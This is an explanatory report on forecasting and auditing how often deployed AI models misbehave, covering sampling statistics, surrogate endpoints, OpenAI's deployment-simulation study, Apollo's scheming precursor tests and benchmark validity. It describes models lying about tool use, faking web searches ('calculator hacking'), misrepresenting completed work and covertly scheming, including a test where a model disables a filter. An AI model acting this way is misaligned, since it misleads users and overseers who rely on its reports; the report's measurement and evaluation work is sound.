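Even thorough auditors learn little from a small sample. Suppose they read N randomly chosen replies and find no false claims. If the real rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works for samples of more than about 30. For the chat developer, 500 replies without a false claim show only that the real rate is probably below 0.6%, three times what the developer can accept. To lower that bound to 0.2%, the developer needs 1,500 replies without a false claim.

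Checking whether a forecast was accurate to within a factor of two takes more data, and the precision depends mainly on how many false claims the auditors find. If they find 5 in 2,500 replies, the observed rate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.47%. A forecast of 0.1% could be too high, about right or almost five times too low. With 20 false claims in 10,000 replies, the interval narrows to between 0.12% and 0.31%. With 100 in 50,000, it is 0.16% to 0.24%, which is narrow enough to be useful. These figures assume that replies are independent, and fifty replies from one long conversation provide less information than fifty from different users.

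Looking for behaviours that nobody has defined yet requires a different calculation. Before examining GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold, the lowest rate at which they could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would need at least 10 occurrences in the sample, which turned out to contain about 700,000 items, and that there would be at most 10 new kinds of misbehaviour. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any above the threshold.

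With ten possible behaviours, each gets a tenth of the 5% error budget. If each has at most a 0.5% chance of occurring too seldom in the sample, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 items) = 0.005

It might seem enough to expect 10 occurrences on average. But counts of rare events vary, and a behaviour with an expected count of 10 would turn up fewer than 10 times in about 46% of samples. With an expected count of 15, the risk is still 7%. It falls to 0.5% when the expected count reaches 20, so

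θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000

The study had only about 200,000 conversations for each of OpenAI's three earlier releases, so the same rule would put the threshold for those releases at 10 per 100,000.

This calculation accounts only for sampling chance. It assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least 10 times, which is a strong assumption when 10 occurrences are 1 item in 70,000. The evidence for it is a single earlier case, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this before release, but Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. If an audit recognised a random half of all occurrences and still needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. A larger sample won't help if the auditors cannot recognise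 the behaviour at all.

Even with a perfect audit, the threshold allows a lot of misbehaviour. In a product that sends a million replies a day, a behaviour just below 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 28 times daily.

### Failures too rare for random sampling

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. Auditors would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 200 million to meet the 20-occurrence standard. Yet a product with 50 million conversations a day would produce five such failures daily.

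Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies could oversample the conversations in which failure is more likely, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a model deletes a user's files without permission in one of every 10 million conversations, or 0.1 per million, and 90% of these cases occur in the 1% of conversations in which it has been cleaning up a disk. The rate within that 1% is 9 per million. A developer with enough traffic could draw 500,000 conversations from this group and expect to find four or five failures, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of a million conversations. The developer would then multiply the group's failure rate by 1%, its share of all conversations, to get 0.09 per million, which is close to the true overall rate.

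The weakness of weighted sampling is in the other 99% of conversations. If the developer also samples 500,000 of those and finds no failures, then by the rule of three the rate there could still be as high as 6 per million, 60 times the rate it is trying to measure. Weighted sampling can therefore find examples of the failure and estimate how common they are where people thought to look, but it can't show that the failure is equally rare everywhere else. Williams and colleagues add that it would also fall short if a model's new abilities or tools caused failures that old conversations don't trigger.

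### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

When medical researchers cannot practically observe an outcome, they use a surrogate endpoint that they can observe sooner or more often. For example, chronic kidney disease may take 10 to 20 years to reach the outcomes that trials usually count, so trials in the early stages of the disease can instead measure how quickly the kidneys lose their filtering capacity.

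A plausible surrogate can be badly wrong. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence that this reduced the risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 to continue with a drug or take a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in every patient they compared.

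In the trial's *Preliminary report (1989)*, which covers an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo. The death rate on the drugs was about 2.5 times as high, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had suppressed the warning sign but increased the deaths it was supposed to warn of. The full *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991)* report attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs to arrhythmia, or abnormal heart rhythm, against 16 on placebo.

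*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (1990)* points out that drug company databases already covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs and gave no indication of the danger. Heart attack survivors often die of heart disease anyway, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell which deaths a drug caused. AI incident records have the same weakness. If a payment system fails after an AI model helped write its code, the record alone does not show whether the system would have failed without the model.

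### Validating a surrogate

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological link. The next is an association in individuals, where patients with worse values of the surrogate go on to have worse outcomes. The strongest is evidence from randomised trials that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve the outcome. The extra heartbeats had a plausible link and an association in individuals, but CAST showed that suppressing them did not help patients.

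To get the strongest evidence, researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They plot each trial as one point, showing the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the surrogate is good, the points lie close to a line. R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the line explains. The line also shows how large an improvement in the surrogate must be to predict a definite benefit. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, add that researchers should test these predictions on trials they did not use to fit the line.

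Germany's health technology institute regards a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, equivalent to an R² of about 0.72. The kidney measure is well above that level. Taylor and colleagues report an R² of 0.97 from analyses that drew on 66 trials. A treatment that slowed the loss of filtering capacity by 0.75 units a year was associated with a 23% lower risk of kidney failure or a similarly serious decline, and a treatment with no effect on the surrogate had little or no effect on the outcome. Many surrogates do much worse. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of surrogates for survival in cancer trials, in which only 23% reached the institute's threshold and 52% had correlations of 0.7 or lower.

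A validated surrogate can also fail for a new type of treatment. Lowering LDL cholesterol with statins predicts fewer cardiovascular deaths, but Taylor and colleagues note that lowering it with fibrates, another class of cholesterol drug, seems less predictive. An AI developer should be equally careful about applying a surrogate to a model trained in a new way.

Suppose the chat developer's real worry is that broken code will reach payment systems because users believed a false claim that the tests had passed. Such failures are rare and may surface months later, so the developer uses the rate of false claims as a surrogate. The link is plausible, and the developer may find that projects with more false claims fail more often. The strongest evidence would come from many experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of the model and check whether the versions that made fewer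 false claims also led to fewer failures. Each experiment would supply one point on the plot and would need a very large number of users because the failures are so rare.

Without that evidence, the developer could repeat the mistake that CAST exposed. It might reduce false claims by training the model to say less about its work. The score would improve, but the model would stop giving honest warnings such as "I haven't run the tests", and more broken code might go unnoticed. When the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate, it expects further trials to confirm the link. The chat developer could similarly commit to following a random sample of users' projects for a year after release and counting the actual failures.

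## Forecasting deployment behaviour and scoring the forecast

After choosing an outcome and a way to count it, a developer can record a predicted rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards. This makes the evaluation a forecast whose error can be measured.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposed an early form of this, called a prediction evaluation. A developer submits a model and some test results to a regulator, for example. The regulator writes a second, more varied set of tests, describes them to the developer without letting it run them, and asks whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer's yes-or-no answers are right only about half the time, it probably doesn't understand how its results generalise, and the regulator might demand more testing or closer monitoring. Chan also suggested comparing the developer's answers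 with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

The outcome in this scheme is another set of tests, and Chan acknowledges that the developer could just run them and skip the predictions. This objection is weaker when the outcome is real use, which nobody can observe in advance. Underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it, but Chan also notes that if a regulator penalises underestimates more heavily, developers have a reason to overestimate everything. The regulator could look for consistent overestimation across many predictions, or judge the developer's reasoning as well as its answers.

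### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has since compared forecasts with real use. Its method, deployment simulation, gives a new model old conversations to continue. The chat developer's pipeline, with its 40,000 recorded requests, is a small version of the same idea. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
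2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze a grader for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

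Suppose a user planning a trip with GPT-5.2 asked in their third message what a certain hotel costs. Williams and colleagues keep the user's three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, then have GPT-5.4 write the third reply. If GPT-5.4 makes up a price and claims to have looked it up, a grader records a case of lying about tools. The researchers write this setup as 5.4 → 5.2, with the replying model on the left and the source of the conversations on the right.

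In real use, GPT-5.4 would also have written the first two replies, and the user might then have asked something else. Simulating a single reply leaves this out, but in preliminary experiments the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Many safety tests use prompts written or selected for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Randomly chosen conversations contain hard cases about as often as users raise them. They also look like normal use, which reduces evaluation awareness. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's limit at failures that occur in about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial tests for rarer ones.

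### Design, baselines and scores

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which they measured from day 7 to day 21 after release.

They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, praise for extremism and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking labelled the last reply in each conversation. When labelling the second group, it could also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

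A complicated forecast is worth the effort only if it beats a simple one, so the study included two baselines. One assumes no change: whatever rate GPT-5.2 had in real use, GPT-5.4 will have too. The other uses OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. To convert failure rates on these prompts into real rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

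log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast. Three models are very few for fitting two numbers. This baseline also covers only nine categories, all of them forbidden content.

The team registered three hypotheses with a public archive before it saw the outcomes. It expected simulation to forecast better than assuming no change, and better than using the difficult prompts. It also expected no new kind of misbehaviour to occur above the study's detection threshold, and its audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none.

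Most of the paper reports multiplicative error. A count of zero would make that ratio infinite, so the researchers apply Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the rate K/N with

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

for K cases in N replies. Zero cases in 200,000 replies become 0.25 per 100,000, while a count of 400 barely changes.

For the registered comparisons with the baselines they used binomial log loss. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N replies show the behaviour, the loss per reply is

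−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Log loss is low when the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Multiplicative error lacks this property. Suppose a forecaster thinks a behaviour's rate is equally likely to be 1 or 100 per 100,000. The answer with the lowest expected multiplicative error is 10, which is certain to be wrong by a factor of ten. Under log loss, the best answer is the average, 50.5, which a developer also needs to estimate how many cases to expect.

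### What simulation forecast well

Simulation usually predicted correctly whether a behaviour would become more or less common. When a forbidden-content category's real rate changed by at least 1.5× from one model to the next, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). The Decoder reported the 92% without saying that it covered only large changes. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

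Much of the gap between simulation and the difficult prompts comes from one category, extremism. The models failed none of the difficult prompts in that category, so this baseline showed no change at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong answer. That is fair, because a test that never finds a failure can't show a trend, but it accounts for three of the baseline's six errors. In the other ten cases, simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts were right seven times.

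The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. GPT-5.2 had done this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 206.8. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have missed this threefold increase.

Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-5.4's real rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate well with them. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates that Williams and colleagues list give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

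### The comparison with no change

In 11 of 20 categories, simulation had a lower log loss than assuming no change, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither forecast were really better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. The study therefore found no support for its main hypothesis.

The typical errors were similar too. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5× for simulation. The rates listed for GPT-5.4 show that simulation was within a factor of two in 15 of 20 categories, and the assumption of no change was in 13. Simulation underestimated the rate in its other five categories, which is the more dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

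The chat developer could tolerate a twofold error. Forecasts for the two categories most like its own question, lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were within 10% of the real rates. But claims of real-world experiences, another form of deception, were more than twice as common as forecast. Before release, the developer could not have known whether the error in its own forecast would be tolerable.

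Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for why simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the pipeline has a fixed bias that matters most where little changed. Simulation was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9.

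OpenAI reasonably considers large changes the most important to forecast, but a developer doesn't learn which rates changed until after release. Selecting only categories that changed by at least 1.5× also guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by at least 1.5× in every one of them.

### Calculator hacking and what each score rewards

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, and had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2. Simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, a multiplicative error of about 21×.

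Log loss measures the same miss differently. Even a perfect forecast has some loss, because nobody can predict individual replies. Subtracting that unavoidable part leaves the excess loss caused by the wrong forecast. For a rare behaviour with real rate θ and forecast p, it is approximately

θ ln(θ/p) − (θ − p)

With both rates per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking gives

35.2 × ln(35.2/1.7) − (35.2 − 1.7) = 106.7 − 33.5 ≈ 73

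This is the total excess over 100,000 replies. The same calculation for other categories gives quite a different ranking from multiplicative error:

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | Excess log loss per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 73 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 105 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 8.7 |
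| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 0.2 |

Claims of real-world experiences were about as common as calculator hacking, but the forecast for them was off by only roughly twofold and added about an eighth as much to the log loss. The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, yet it added more to the log loss than the 21-fold miss because the behaviour was nine times as common. Log loss mostly reflects accuracy on common behaviours, whereas multiplicative error weights every category equally. Neither accounts for severity, so a developer that worries more about extremist propaganda than about a mislabelled calculation has to weight the categories itself.

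The table also helps explain how simulation could win 11 categories and still do worse on average. Compared with the assumption of no change, its log loss was about 97 points lower on lying about tools, but about 100 points higher on fabricated facts and 57 points higher on calculator hacking.

Log loss also penalises overestimates (false alarms) more than underestimates (missed warnings) by the same factor. If the real rate is θ, a forecast of half that rate adds 0.19θ to the expected loss, while a forecast of double adds 0.31θ. For a 21-fold error, an underestimate adds about 2θ and an overestimate about 17θ. Chan's concern, however, was that missed warnings may do more harm than false alarms. A developer could use log loss to compare forecasting methods and set a separate limit on underestimates for release decisions.

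### The registration and its corrections

These results come from revised forecasts that the team registered on 20 April 2026, too late to inform OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4. The team had registered its first set on 6 March. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and revised the forecasts, but left the categories, outcome window, hypotheses and statistical tests unchanged. Williams and colleagues report that nobody on the team inspected the outcomes used for validation until 21 April, so the team made the revised forecasts without having seen those outcomes.

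Williams and colleagues describe the registration of 6 March as before release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March. The study's outcome window of 12 to 26 March also fits a release on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the registration still came before the window opened.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was a bug in the code for the difficult-prompts baseline, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's real rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and so made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was.

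| Stage | Simulation against no change | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | Lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Lower loss in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | Lower loss in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Lower loss in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | Lower loss in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Lower loss in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The copying error shows how much a single common category can influence average log loss. With the wrong figure, the average over all 20 categories favoured simulation. Replacing 74 with 267.7 is enough to reverse that result, according to the formula for excess loss.

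The final p-value for simulation against the difficult prompts is 0.047, below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmatory because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The p-value comes from a sign-flip test, which assumes that if the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in loss would be equally likely to favour either one. With nine categories, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give an average at least as favourable to simulation as the observed one, so p = 24/512. The test treats the categories as independent, though some, such as hate and harassment, may well rise together.

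The size of the advantage also depends on three categories, sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism, which account for about 97% of it. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast from the fitted line was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. The extremism prompts had produced no failures from any of the earlier models either. So simulation was largely beating test sets that had stopped producing failures in those categories. The result is still useful because developers do rely on such test sets.

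The March forecasts are the ones to judge OpenAI's knowledge at release by, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. The April changes improved the forecasts on average but not in every category. For example, OpenAI estimated in the system card that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, further from the real rate of 63.4.

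### Separating a poor simulation from changed usage

A forecast from old conversations can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4, the 5.4 → 5.4 arrangement. The model and conversations are then the same as in real use, so any systematic difference in the rate must come from the environment, such as the sampling software or the tools. Comparing 5.4 → 5.4 with 5.4 → 5.2 keeps the environment constant and shows the effect of the older conversations. The two errors multiply to give the total:

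forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2 / 5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4 / real rate)

Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. For calculator hacking, the environment therefore accounted for at least a factor of eight (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8). The researchers suspect that the main cause was their sampling software, which differed from the software that served real users, and they have since fixed it. They find the environment's large role encouraging because improving a simulation is easier than predicting how people will change their habits. After the study, they also concluded that they should probably have drawn conversations from the most recent traffic instead of a long period.

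Before a release, a developer can run the same check by simulating its current model on that model's own traffic, where it already knows the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2× for this check on GPT-5.5. This result shows that the environment worked for GPT-5.5, but a new model that uses tools differently could still expose a fault in it.

OpenAI also reduced the effect of any remaining bias by simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, and GPT-5.5, then reporting the predicted change between them. If the simulated environment halves both rates, their ratio is still right. OpenAI predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It tested each change at the 10% level without correcting for the number of comparisons,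 so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

The GPT-5.4 figures suggest that such ratios can help, but not reliably. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the unadjusted forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same adjustment would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110.

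### Simulated tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model acts on the outside world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting online services that have all changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

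Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, the tool simulator, write the responses that the agent's tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
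- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

The original conversation also helps reproduce failures such as a brief service outage, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the judge cannot tell them apart, it should choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the four sources and in 49.5% with all of them.

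This is a strong improvement, but it shows only that one judge could not tell the difference. That judge may have missed the tool simulator's mistakes because both were GPT-5.4. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by alternately improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds. Even a realistic-looking simulation could produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour if it rarely created the situations that lead to misbehaviour. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic provided more direct evidence, because it gave rates close to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars".

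That comparison covers a model whose behaviour OpenAI could already observe. OpenAI also forecast that a new model, GPT-5.5, would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but that forecast still had to be compared with GPT-5.5's real use. In September 2026, OpenAI reported using the method to simulate more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This forecast also needs to be compared with observed behaviour.

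### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI trained the models, built the graders, made the forecasts, held the outcome data and corrected the analysis. Outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison because the conversations are private, but they can run a rougher version on public chat data. The team constrained itself by registering its plans, and it disclosed two corrections that weakened its case. But OpenAI's public summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning that the team revised them after release, which the paper discloses.

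An outside body could make the next test more convincing with little effort. It could hold the frozen forecasts and receive the outcome counts directly, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's account of who saw what and when. With confidential access to a sample of conversations, it could also check the labels with its own graders, in case OpenAI's graders miss the same cases before and after release.

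OpenAI published its next forecast, for GPT-5.5, before the model's release but could not properly test it. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the simulation pipeline had since changed too much for a fair comparison between the estimates and GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI promises to make such comparisons a priority in future. A developer can avoid the problem by archiving each pipeline with its forecasts and running the old graders on the new traffic once more before retiring them.

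## How well other evaluations have predicted outcomes

OpenAI's deployment simulation is unusual because it was checked against the rate of a behaviour in real conversations. Researchers more often test whether an evaluation is predictive by comparing it with a second evaluation, which is quicker and needs no private data. Some have compared benchmark results with people's work, but usually for only a few models.

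### Tests that predict other tests

Commonsense benchmarks contain questions such as which of four endings to an everyday story is plausible. People often take a high score as evidence that a model understands ordinary situations. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether the scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that need similar background knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or what a speaker is hinting at. Those eight tasks are the outcome in this study, and all are multiple-choice tests too.

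High commonsense benchmark scores correlated with good performance on only a few of the eight tasks. The correlation was clearest for False Beliefs, which is about characters who are mistaken, and TRIP, which is about physical events in short stories. On a task about implied meaning, models with higher commonsense scores did worse by one of the two measures. On average, only about one of the three models with the highest benchmark scores was also among the three best at another task.

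Repairing the benchmarks didn't improve their predictions. Other researchers had published revised versions of all four, with bad items removed or sentences rephrased. Three of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals had. The fourth ranked them differently and predicted False Beliefs less well (a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original).

A second comparison, closer to a safety decision, concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the goals of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, built "precursor" tests of two abilities that scheming would require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. Scores on these tests were meant to give developers an early warning. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

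Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares precursor tests with in-context scheming tests on 22 models, with 100 runs of each test per model. In one precursor test, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice the filter and disable it. Each test came in easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo rated the predictive power of the precursor tests as low to medium. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were useless or misleading.

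Even very capable models often scored zero on the hard versions, many of which depend on one unexpected insight, such as suspecting that something is altering one's own output. These scores could be dangerously misleading, because a developer who saw them might conclude that scheming was still far off. Apollo also looked for warning thresholds, such as a precursor score below which no model scored more than 0.1 on scheming. The thresholds with few exceptions were often almost trivial.

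The outcome is again a test, which Apollo considers imperfect because it mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do. The analysis also compares scores on the same 22 models. Giving early warning would require predicting from today's model how its successors will behave, which is harder.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an IBM-led position paper (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 competition as evidence that leaderboards don't predict performance elsewhere. The competition had 149 teams and was for AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.13 between public and hidden scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

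The figure is correct, but 149 is the number of teams that registered. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation rests on 13 entries. All 13 ran the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, and differed in the code that carried out a fixed plan, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a benchmark can rank different models.

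Both tests were also short, with 11 scenarios each. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, equivalent to three scenarios, while two other teams rose by the equivalent of two. If an entry's true success rate is 55%, the standard deviation of its result is √(11 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 1.65 scenarios, so chance alone could reorder much of the table. The 95% interval for the correlation is about −0.64 to +0.45, and the position paper presents the result as only suggestive.

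In the competition's other track, where 20 teams competed on planning, the rank correlation was 0.69. But the average score fell from 54.0 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones, so the public scores predicted the teams' order better than their hidden scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern across eight agent benchmarks, where predictions of rank held up better than predictions of scores. In one case the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 even though the predicted scores were less accurate than guessing the average score for every agent. Ranks are enough for a buyer who only wants the better of two agents, but the chat developer needs the rate itself because it accepts false claims in at most 0.2% of replies.

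Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues define predictive validity as the correlation between agents' ranks on familiar scenarios and on new, hidden ones, which are also a test. They acknowledge that they have no data on real-world outcomes, such as how often human operators override an agent. They do report that, before any deployment in a factory, success on another industrial benchmark fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when researchers rewrote the requests in the vague style of real operators.

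### Benchmarks and real work

Software is a convenient field for comparing benchmark scores with real work because projects already have maintainers, who decide whether proposed changes are good enough to accept. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real issues from open-source projects and checks its fixes with automated tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 fixes by five models. Nearly all of the fixes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

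Maintainers disagree, so METR also gave them human-written fixes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of those. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor style, breaking other code, and not solving the problem. METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after feedback.

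The choice of grader also affects METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The Decoder reports that, on METR's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded automatically and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions.

Five models are too few to show that halving every benchmark score would be a stable correction for the gap. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. If the gap is growing, a correction based on older models will leave newer models' scores too high.

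In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability, because agents rarely do as well in real settings. The maintainers' reviews support this for coding. METR was similarly cautious about Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results, which had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real gain. But it would be unsafe to treat every test as an upper bound, because a model that scores zero on one of Apollo's hard precursor tests may still have the ability the test was meant to detect.

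In biology, benchmark scores can be compared with what people manage to do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Benchmark scores from the same period would have led many people to expect a clear benefit from AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

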